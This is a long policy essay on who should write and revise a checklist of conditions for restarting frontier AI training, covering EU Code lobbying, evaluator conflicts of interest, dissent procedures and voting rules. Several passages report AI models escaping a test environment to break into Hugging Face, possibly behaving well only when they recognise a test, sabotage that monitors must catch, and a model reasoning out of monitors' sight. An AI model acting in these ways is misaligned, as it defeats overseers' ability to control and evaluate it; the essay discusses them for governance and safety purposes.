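The process for drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had many of the safeguards reformers ask for. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About a thousand people could comment on successive drafts over nine months. After the final text appeared in July 2025, the Commission and a board of member states judged it adequate, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

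The companies still had better access. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, draws on insider interviews and confidential lobbying papers. It describes separate workshops between the chairs and model developers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list. About 350 other organisations could not attend and did not receive the promised minutes. At their own meetings they submitted questions through an app, voted on which ones officials should answer, and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

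The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice changed in several important ways between its second draft, in December 2024, and its third, in March 2025. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to the second draft's key performance indicators (measurable targets) and to mandatory third-party risk assessments. It also asked for "reasonable efforts" in place of firmer copyright duties. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version.

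| Second draft | Who objected | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Key performance indicators | The paper in the German register | None, but sharper reporting duties |
| Companies must assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination | Google and Microsoft, in identical words | Moved to a list of risks for "potential consideration" |
| Copyright checks on other parties' datasets | Google, Microsoft and the paper in the German register | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |

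The drafts and lobbying papers show that some of the world's largest companies got much of what they had asked for, but this doesn't prove that their requests caused the changes. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code*, the drafters said that developers cannot know all the ways in which others use a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for violations of people's rights. An independent expert could sincerely believe that.

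The loss of the performance indicators is the most worrying change for a restart checklist, because they served the same purpose as the standard in a checklist item. The third draft looked substantial because it still contained 18 commitments, but it no longer set measurable targets that companies could miss.

The companies did not get everything they wanted. The final Code also requires developers to draw up their own list of other large-scale risks their models might pose, and it still calls for independent outside evaluation of many high-risk models, with exceptions. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, as saying that members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright but that companies had obtained "important concessions".

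The companies' best bargaining tool was the threat not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that some in the EU had come to judge the Code by whether big technology companies signed it. They report that, near the end of the drafting, the Commission gave a few American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The Code eventually had 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

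A halt backed by law would reverse the bargaining positions, because a company that rejected the checklist could not resume training. Under a voluntary agreement among companies, threatening to walk out would work as well as it did in Brussels.

The Commission also hired three consulting firms to help prepare meetings and summarise comments. One was a partner of Microsoft, another belonged to Accenture, and the third had Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its paying members. Euronews (2025) reported that campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. But anyone who summarises a thousand comments can leave out an inconvenient one, so an author's conflict-of-interest rules should cover its support staff.

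The argument continued after official approval. A member of the European Parliament complained about possible discrepancies between the Code and the AI Act, and the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to explain them, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

### The cartel charge

Critics of Dario Amodei's proposals to slow AI development fear that big companies would use strict rules to protect themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a coordinated slowdown would let Anthropic and its main rivals spend less on training without fear of falling behind. It also says that newcomers would struggle with the cost of regulation and that an agreement with China would restrain the makers of cheap open models. The article compares Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver to the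 cartels that the US government encouraged in the 1930s.

The incentive is real, but Anthropic's framework would cover only companies with large AI revenues or research budgets, and so exempt most start-ups. A halt above a fixed level of capability would also let weaker companies catch up with the leaders. Incumbents would gain more from a checklist that only they could afford to satisfy, which is a good reason not to let them write it alone.

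The article also alleges that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic. The allegation matters when choosing who writes the checklist because METR developed an early version of the approach behind many companies' safety policies, and whoever writes the checklist would probably start from those policies.

The American Conservative claims that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It correctly notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. She is Dario Amodei's sister. By the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR. METR became independent in 2023. Its current donor list does not include the grantmaker under either name, although the list is not exhaustive.

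In a viral post, the writer Kevin Bass made the more elaborate claim that Anthropic shares linked to Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind much of Coefficient Giving's funding, ultimately support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify this. Moskovitz says the shares belong entirely to a foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive says they did not go to Coefficient. The shares exist, but neither article traces money from them to METR.

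Accenture's tie to Anthropic is simpler, because Anthropic pays it. The American Conservative puts the contract at $1 billion over five years. That would be well under 1% of Accenture's revenue but could be a large share of the income of Faculty, the Accenture business that will work with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence among the things evaluators need. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

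METR has confirmed some of the social ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant this close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff have worked at Anthropic.

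METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies. Its supporters include UK AISI, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical help. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier companies in order to follow those companies' increasingly complex safety arguments.

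METR uses large amounts of free computing power from the companies and needs their permission to see anything confidential. This dependence is a better argument against METR than the family connection. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to NDTV. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

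### A chair with public views

Yoshua Bengio, who has a leading role in both international AI reports, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The second statement is almost a restart condition itself. A company or government that disliked a checklist he had edited could say he had made up his mind before seeing the evidence.

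One answer is that Bengio's views are public, so readers can allow for them. Almost anyone who understands the subject has an opinion, and excluding people who state theirs publicly would favour those who keep quiet. On the UN panel, he must also reach broad consensus with 39 other members. That protection is weaker at the International AI Safety Report, where he decides the final text.

A narrower objection, which is harder to answer, is that an item requiring safety by design could favour the approach of Bengio's own organisation. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing AI meant to be safe by design. He could reasonably step aside from that item and still work on the others.

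### Disclosure and recusal

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, adopted in 2011, makes the same distinction. It treats a strongly held view as a bias, which the IPCC manages by putting people with different perspectives on the same team. Someone has a conflict of interest if they could gain directly and materially from a report's contents.

IPCC authors, review editors and senior officials declare their professional and financial interests before they are appointed, and report later changes. People who cannot resolve a conflict cannot serve, but the IPCC can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique if it can manage the conflict and discloses it publicly.

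A checklist author that copied this policy might need the exception constantly, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for a developer or own shares in one. The author could let them give evidence and comment on drafts but exclude them from decisions about the standard. The IPCC also keeps the declarations confidential, but a checklist author should publish them, given how quickly rumours about METR spread.

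Evaluators and funders already have rules on conflicts of interest. METR refuses payment from AI companies. Under *Our norms*, Apollo Research generally asks the organisations that commission its work for a fair market fee, but it will not accept a fee that depends on the result. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to update their disclosures at least once a year, and may remove them from a grant.

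Rules about money do little to limit influence through friendships and shared offices. Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted measures would not stop officials and companies from coming to think alike, and most doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. An author could reduce the problem by recruiting people from other fields and countries, though the recruits would need time to learn the subject.

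### Public funding and random selection

Public funding would free an author from dependence on companies and private donors. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that industry-wide initiatives are not necessarily independent when leading developers provide nearly all their money. But a government that pays the author every year can threaten to stop. A levy on all developers, paid into a multi-year fund that none of them controls, would make such threats harder. The fund would have to pay for computing as well as salaries, or the author would still depend on free access from the companies it was writing rules for.

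Random selection would make appointments harder to control. The adopter would publish its criteria, admit everyone who met them to a pool, and draw the members by lot. Venice chose its doges for five centuries through alternating rounds of lotteries and votes, partly so that no family could arrange the result.

Chance can still produce a lopsided panel. If 40% of the pool had worked for a developer, those people would hold a majority on about 16% of random 12-member panels. The adopter could prevent this by drawing a fixed number of members from each group.

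A lottery also shifts the dispute from who the members should be to who should be eligible. If the adopter required five years' experience of training frontier models, the pool would consist mostly of people from the companies. If it excluded anyone who had ever worked for a developer, few members would have worked on such a model.

### Dividing the work

If one author writes the whole checklist, it can choose each problem and its pass mark together, perhaps knowing which version a particular company's model would meet. An adopter could prevent this by having a scientific panel name the problems and the evidence, and a separate public body set the pass marks. In the EU, the same group of experts handled the list of risks and the performance indicators, and weakened both in the same draft.

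Simply splitting the job could make capture easier, though, because an item is useless if either part fails. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of capturing any one body. Its chance of capturing a single author is 30%, but its chance of capturing at least one of two bodies is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. One may be enough, since a captured panel could leave out an important problem and the other body, if captured, could set a pass mark that every model would meet. A group that wanted no restart would have the same two chances, because it could get the panel to include an impossible problem or the other body to set an impossible pass mark.

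The division helps if each body can expose the other's mistakes. The panel could object publicly when a pass mark was too low to support the claim that a model was safe. The body setting the marks could object when the panel left out a known problem or demanded evidence that nobody could produce. If each had to publish its reasons for dismissing an objection, a company would have to capture both bodies to weaken an item quietly. On the same assumption, the chance of capturing both would fall to 0.3², or 9%.

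The 9% figure also assumes that capturing one body makes it no easier to capture the other. That would be wrong if both relied on the same developers for information, since one withheld result could mislead both. At least one body would therefore need a legal right to inspect the developers' records.

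## How lasting disagreement among experts gets onto the list

Even if the body writing the checklist is independent and can inspect every developer's records, its members will still disagree. Some disputes end once everyone has read the same evidence, but the body must also decide whether to list the items that members continue to dispute.

### Three disagreements

Experts can disagree about whether a problem belongs on the list, what evidence would show it is solved, and whether that evidence exists yet.

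Experts could disagree about whether monitoring belongs on the list. A catastrophe sceptic might think that developers need not be able to monitor a model before they train it, since operators can restrict its use later. Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan agree that monitoring matters, but they disagree about the evidence on whether it needs a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

People can disagree about whether evidence has arrived. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that in July, during an internal OpenAI test, models working on a cybersecurity benchmark exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yann LeCun blames recent security incidents mainly on poor engineering. If a checklist item required models to respect the limits of their test environment,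 one assessor might count the break-in against the models, while another might blame OpenAI's network security.

These disputes need different remedies. Whether a problem belongs on the list depends partly on how much risk people will tolerate, and the adopter should decide how much that is. When experts disagree about evidence, they can often narrow the dispute by designing a test together, or the author can require both sides' tests. Assessors judge the results, but the author should state in the item what happens if they disagree.

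A single vote on a finished item combines disagreement about the problem with disagreement about the evidence. Suppose 20 members vote on the item requiring monitors to catch at least 99% of sabotage attempts, and it passes 12 to 8. Four of the eight opponents think monitoring is unnecessary, and the other four think a laboratory score proves too little. The item looks controversial, but 16 of the 20 members want monitoring on the list. Separate votes on the problem and the evidence would show this.

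### How far AI researchers disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that respondents split into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they cannot. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) These views correlated strongly with how soon respondents wanted developers to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Still, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

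Respondents who had never heard of terms such as "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors) were notably less worried. Some scepticism may therefore come from not knowing the research. But the scepticism could also come first, because people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to learn the vocabulary. A panel could ask all its members to read the same material before they vote, but this may not change many minds, since weeks of reading and argument hardly changed the sceptics' views in the 2023 forecasting study.

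*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, traced many differences in experts' views of AI risk to what they expected society to do about the risks, how well they thought it would work, and how fast they expected AI to improve. Two experts could agree about how a model would behave and still give very different odds of disaster because only one of them trusts governments to step in. A checklist author could separate disagreement about the model from disagreement about society's response by asking experts how dangerous an unsolved problem would be if nobody took further precautions.

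Experts also agree more about the present than the future. When Song and colleagues wrote in 2025, experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the day could not escape human control, but not about whether systems built over the next several years could. A restart checklist is mostly about those later systems.

### The IPCC's confidence scale

The IPCC's authors record uncertainty by grading their findings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two ratings for them to use: evidence is limited, medium or robust, and agreement is low, medium or high. The authors use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings. They must also explain how they reached each judgement.

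The IPCC expresses probability on a likelihood scale, which is separate from this confidence scale. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very unlikely" a chance of at most 10%. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

A checklist author might grade three claims about monitoring like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
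|---|---|---|
| Some models can recognise that they are being tested | Robust | High |
| Monitors catch most sabotage by models that reason in writing | Medium | High |
| The same monitors will work on the next generation of models | Limited | Low |

An adopter could tell from the grades that an item relying on the last claim is much shakier than one relying on the first, but not why the experts disagreed. A panel could report "low agreement" because its members split into two confident camps, in which case it might need a better experiment, or because they were all unsure, in which case it might need more time.

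Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that members write down their assessments before the discussion starts. A checklist panel could do this in an hour, and would then have a record of what people thought before the most senior person spoke.

### What a consensus can leave out

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus drew attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, was an IPCC author.

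Their main example was sea level. The IPCC's 2007 summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. According to extracts in Grist, that range left out the possibility that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would flow into the sea much faster, because the models could not reproduce the process. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The summary mentioned that the ice sheets might contribute more, but its range was narrower and its upper limit lower than in the previous report, even though recent observations had shown that the models were missing something.

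Susan Solomon, Richard Alley and three other scientists who had worked on the IPCC report replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that several of these statements were misleading. Skeptical Science's *How the IPCC is more likely to underestimate the climate response* recounts their argument that the report had openly said scientists could not agree on how much fast melting might add.

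Both sides had a point, because the caveat was there but people quoted the 59 cm without it. A restart checklist could go wrong in the same way. If the author printed "99%" in the item and explained in a note that the test might miss sabotage by a model that recognised it was being tested, legislators would probably copy the 99% into law and leave out the note.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) found in *The rapid disintegration of projections* that the West Antarctic estimate disappeared partly for scientific reasons and partly because of how the IPCC had selected its authors and how they worked together in their writing groups. A problem could likewise drop off a restart checklist because of who happened to be on the working group.

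The IPCC's practice has since moved closer to the critics' position. Its 2010 guidance, which followed an outside review, encourages authors to report unlikely outcomes with large consequences. It also lets them publish low-confidence findings if the subject is of major concern and they explain why they are including them. In 2021 the IPCC reported, with "low confidence", that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions.

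Oppenheimer's complaint was not a call for scientists to stop looking for common ground. *UN sea-level report misinterprets already-stark IPCC assessment* (Kopp, Drijfhout and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, defended the IPCC's review process after UN staff issued a more alarming update without it. A checklist author could heed both the complaint and the paper by reviewing the evidence carefully and then printing the severe possibility next to the main finding, in type of the same size.

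### Dissent in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began with a formal right to dissent. Its procedures, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), require the chair to seek consensus among the experts whom governments nominate and to make the final decision if there is none. Any nominee who still disagrees with the near-final text may have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

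The interim report of May 2024 has a one-page section headed "Differing views". The tables of contents of the first full edition (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*) and the 2026 edition list no such section. The procedures, which covered only the interim report and the first full edition, also permitted footnotes.

The full editions mostly discuss disagreement in the main text. In 2025 the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and they described the range of expert views on losing control of AI. This is honest and suits a survey of the evidence, but a government deciding whether training should restart would also want to know how many experts held each view, who they were, and what would change their minds.

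The right to dissent also belonged to the government nominees, who advised on the text, and not to its drafters. A checklist panel should give drafters that right too, since they are the most likely to know which problems the final wording hides.

### Minority opinions and individual estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He threatened to take his name off the report unless it included his own assessment of the shuttle's reliability, and the commission printed it as an appendix. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Because the appendix gave these numbers, later readers could check which group was closer against the shuttle's final record of two losses in 135 missions, or about 1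 in 68.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a structure that would have made dissent routine, though the UN chose a different one. A council of 40 governments would approve the experts' main report. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. The experts would be expected to include every credible position.

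A checklist author would also benefit from making it easy to object and hard to change the text. But a checklist cannot include every credible position the way a report can. If experts disagree about whether developers must solve a problem before resuming training, companies still need to know which rule applies.

Individual estimates show the adopter how opinions are spread. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues used research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD to give policymakers more specific forecasts and scenarios. A checklist author that uses such numbers should publish the whole spread. The two camps in the 2023 forecasting study finished with median risk estimates of 0.12% and 20%, and the average of about 10% is typical of neither camp.

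### "Pacing the Frontier"

People who want very different things can sign the same short text. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included Pachocki, Kaplan and Dario Amodei.

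*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the day the list came out, has 1,134 signatories and 70 public comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands.

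They could all sign because the text left open what the tools would be, who would use them and when. As a checklist item, it would name a problem without giving the evidence or the standard. A panel could quickly agree on many such items, and an adopter might then believe the experts had settled the conditions for a restart.

Readers can also mistake a vague text for a stronger one. The Decoder stressed that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down and had not called for a pause, but CNN's headline said they were calling for a slowdown. The published comments help correct that impression, but only about 6% of the signatories on the saved list had left one. The rest may have understood the text in ways that nobody has recorded.

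### Twenty experts and ten items

Once the items are specific, the panel needs a voting rule. Suppose 20 experts vote on ten proposed items, which get 20, 19, 18, 16, 14, 12, 9, 7, 5 and 3 votes. Suppose also that developers must meet every item on the list before they restart, and that each item independently has an 80% chance of being met within five years. With *n* items, the chance of a restart in that time is 0.8 to the power *n*.

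| Votes needed to add an item | Items on the list | Chance of restarting within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 3 | 51% |
| A majority (11) | 6 | 26% |
| Any five sponsors | 9 | 13% |

The experts hold the same opinions in every row. The choice of voting rule is one of the biggest decisions about how long the halt lasts, even if an adopter treats it as routine.

These chances depend on the assumption that the items are independent. If every item depended on the same scientific breakthrough, developers would meet all of them or none, and the chance of a restart would be 80% under every rule. One very hard item can also lower the chance of a restart more than several ordinary ones. If the item with five votes required a proof with only a 1% chance of being found in time, the chance of meeting all nine items would fall from 13% to about 0.2%.

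A list is not better just because it makes restarting more likely. Requiring 18 votes to include an item leaves out one that 16 of the 20 experts thought necessary. Letting five experts sponsor an item protects minorities, but it also lets those five extend a halt that the other 15 would end.

A cautious adopter might also require 18 votes to remove an item, to make the list harder to weaken. Any three members could then keep an item on the list, just as any three can keep one off when adding it takes 18 votes. If the first draft contained all ten items, even the least popular would stay on the list, because only 17 members would vote to remove it. The chance of a restart within five years would then be 11%.

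If it took 18 votes to add or remove an item, seven of the ten items would stay wherever the first draft had put them, and whoever wrote that draft would have more influence than most of the voters. If it took 12 votes, only the item with nine votes would stay where the draft had put it, because it would have too few supporters to be added and too few opponents to be removed.

### A workable dissent record

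Whatever the rule, some members will lose votes on things they consider vital. A dissent record is a published statement of who disagreed with an item, why, and what would change their minds. The safety institutes' network already publishes open questions alongside its points of agreement, but a restart needs more detail than that. For the 99% monitoring item, a record might look like this (all the entries are invented):

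| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Does the problem belong on the list? | 16 yes, 4 no |
| Is the test good enough? | 12 yes, 4 no, 4 abstained |
| Members' estimates before discussion | A 0.01% to 30% chance that a model which passes still commits serious sabotage within a year; median 2% |
| Objection to the test | A model that recognises the test may behave well only there |
| Wording the objectors would accept | The same score, plus evidence that the model did not recognise the test |
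| What would change their minds | Two successive models for which monitors perform as well in real use as in the test |
| Majority's reply | Nobody can yet show reliably that a model has not recognised a test |

A full record would also explain why the four members thought monitoring unnecessary. Each objection should fit on a page and appear beside the item it concerns, because readers of a summary rarely look for an appendix. The majority should have to answer each objection. In this example the majority concedes a good deal in its reply, and an adopter who read it might also ask for evidence from real use.

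Naming dissenters lets readers check for conflicts of interest, but it may discourage people who work for developers from dissenting. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the saved copy of "Pacing the Frontier" were anonymous, even though they were agreeing with their own bosses. As a compromise, the author could publish a dissenter's employer and reasons but give the name only to the adopter.

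Developers will also use the record of dissents. A company that failed the monitoring item could quote, in court or in advertisements, the four members who thought the item unnecessary. When the adopter adopts the list, it should therefore state that a dissent does not suspend an item, just as a judge's published dissent does not suspend a ruling. Some members may also compromise less if they know they can publish an objection instead. That is a drawback, though probably a smaller one than wording so vague that everybody can sign it.

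### When a minority thinks an item is missing

Dissenting experts may warn that an unnecessary item would cause delay, or that a missing item could let companies meet the whole list and still build something dangerous. The adopter especially needs a procedure for handling the second kind of warning, because a mistake there might be impossible to undo.

Expert minorities have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. Oppenheimer and colleagues recalled that scientists began projecting damage to the ozone layer in 1974, using models of reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which most researchers discounted but some were concerned about. In 1985 researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the neglected reactions turned out to be the missing cause. By contrast, the accidents that some biologists feared from recombinant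 DNA did not happen.

The adopter should first ask the minority to write the item in full, stating the problem, the evidence required and the standard. The problem may already be on the list, with only the test in dispute. If the minority demands a proof that nobody knows how to give, the adopter should ask for the weakest result that would satisfy it. Members who cannot describe any such result may still be right, but they are asking for a permanent ban, and the adopter should debate their demand as one.

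The adopter can then compare the expected damage from including the item and from leaving it out. Suppose it thinks the minority has a 5% chance of being right and that, if so, leaving the item out would do 100 times as much damage as the delay from including it. The expected damage from leaving it out is five times the damage from the delay, so the item should go on the list even though the minority is probably wrong.

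If the adopter relied on this calculation alone, a minority could justify any item by exaggerating the possible damage. The adopter should therefore consider only items with some minimum support, perhaps from five of the 20 members, and ask outside experts to estimate the probability and the damage. It should also check whether the sponsors would gain from a longer halt.

The adopter can also include the item in a limited form. It could apply the item only to models above a stated level of capability, or follow the Asilomar approach and allow limited training under strict security while researchers test whether the danger is real. If the adopter leaves the item out, it should publish its reasons beside the minority's and name the experimental result that would make it reconsider, so that researchers know which experiment to run.

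## How often the list should change

A researcher who settles a disputed question about an item needs the list to change when the result comes in, but a company that has worked towards that item for two years needs it to stay the same. If the author seldom revises the list, developers can pass tests that no longer measure much or keep working on requirements that new research has made pointless. Frequent revision leaves developers working towards requirements that keep changing, and every revision is another chance to weaken an item quietly.

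### Five revision cycles

Bodies that do similar work revise their texts at different rates. The IPCC publishes an assessment every five to seven years (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026). The International AI Safety Report comes out yearly, and its writers added two shorter updates in late 2025, the second on 25 November (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). The UN panel also reports yearly, and the United Nations (2026) promised thematic briefs as well.

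The EU published its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about two months late (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The EU's AI Office will review it at least every two years (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

| Text | Cycle | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | Five to seven years | Sixth finished in 2023; no agreed dates for the seventh's main reports |
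| EU Code of Practice | Review at least every two years | First version still in use |
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with updates | Second edition published in 2026 |
| UN panel's report | Yearly, with briefs | Preliminary report in July 2026; first full report due in 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposed framework | Criteria reviewed at least yearly | A proposal from June 2026 |

An outdated scientific report does limited harm, because readers can look up newer research. But the Code and Anthropic's framework set duties for companies, so an outdated line in either can excuse a company or restrict it for no good reason. A restart checklist would have the same problem.

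Under Anthropic's framework, developers would report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder. Officials would review once a year which companies the rules cover. Anthropic also expects the rules to switch from measuring the computing power used in training to measuring capabilities, since dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

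Requiring members to agree on the timetable can cause deadlock. At the IPCC, governments have failed at six meetings in a row since January 2024 to agree on dates for the seventh assessment. Choosing the dates is normally a formality, as the delegation from Antigua and Barbuda pointed out in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three main reports in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, arguing that haste would harm the science and shut out poorer countries, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

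By October 2026, after nearly three years of argument, the IPCC delegates had four timetables to choose from. The last report would appear in September 2028 under the fastest and in July 2029 under the slowest, a difference of ten months (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

On 4 December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off deciding the timetable for the IPCC's reports until a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready in 2028 only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026 (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). If Skea was right, the countries that wanted more time have got it without persuading the others. Anyone who wanted to keep the current version of a restart checklist could likewise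 delay the decision on when to revise it.

### A monitorability item from 2025

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which described models' written reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to catch misbehaviour. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they asked developers to build standard tests of how well people can monitor this reasoning, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

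Developers did some of this quickly. In a talk released in November 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak, the paper's lead author, said he was pleased that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. In December OpenAI introduced a set of tests designed by Guan and colleagues, who warned that monitorability might be fragile as systems grew (*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, 2025). OpenAI also found that its models struggled to control their written reasoning, which it called reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

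By September 2026 OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, that was harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on its system card, says the model is much better than its predecessor at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it does write. TNW reported that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it could solve hard competition math problems "entirely in its head". Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 paper, warned that month that OpenAI could rely on the method less and less.

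Suppose a restart checklist had included an item on monitorability in July 2025. What it was worth 14 months later would depend on the wording:

- "Developers measure and publish the monitorability of their models." OpenAI could have met this in 2025 and would meet it still, because a system card that reports worse monitoring is still a report.
- "Monitors that read written reasoning catch at least 99% of sabotage attempts on a standard set of tasks." A drafter in 2025 would have picked tasks that models of the day could not do without writing. Astra might do some of them in its head and leave the monitors nothing to read. It would then fail, as it should, but its developer could pass by training it to write more on those particular tasks.
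- "The developer can tell what the model is doing well enough to prevent serious harm." This has aged best, though only because it leaves the evidence to the assessor.

In all three cases, the problem is as important as it was in 2025, but the evidence has lost value. The checklist's author could therefore revise the problems rarely and the evidence often. It would also have to recheck items that developers had already met. Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, so the same model might improve on one item and get worse on another.

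A yearly review could easily have missed the change. A list published in July 2025 would have been reviewed in July 2026, shortly before the argument about Astra, and not again until July 2027. The EU's Code, which dates from the same month as the monitorability paper, requires companies to give the AI Office five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. As TNW pointed out, inputs and outputs are what remains when a model stops writing out its reasoning. Companies can still follow the rule as written, but officials may learn less from the samples, and the Code's first review may not come until 2027.

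The case probably exaggerates how fast a list would go out of date during a halt, because a halt might have prevented OpenAI from training Astra. The list would still go somewhat out of date, since developers could keep changing how they train and use models below the limit. One of Pachocki's reasons, that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and tools, does not require a larger model. The list would go out of date fastest just after the first restart, when a mistake in it could do the most damage.

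### Twelve items

A growing list can delay a restart for much longer than one would expect from the number of new items. Suppose the list starts with 12 items and researchers solve three a year. If the author adds *a* items a year, the list shrinks by 3 − *a* a year, so clearing it takes 12 ÷ (3 − *a*) years.

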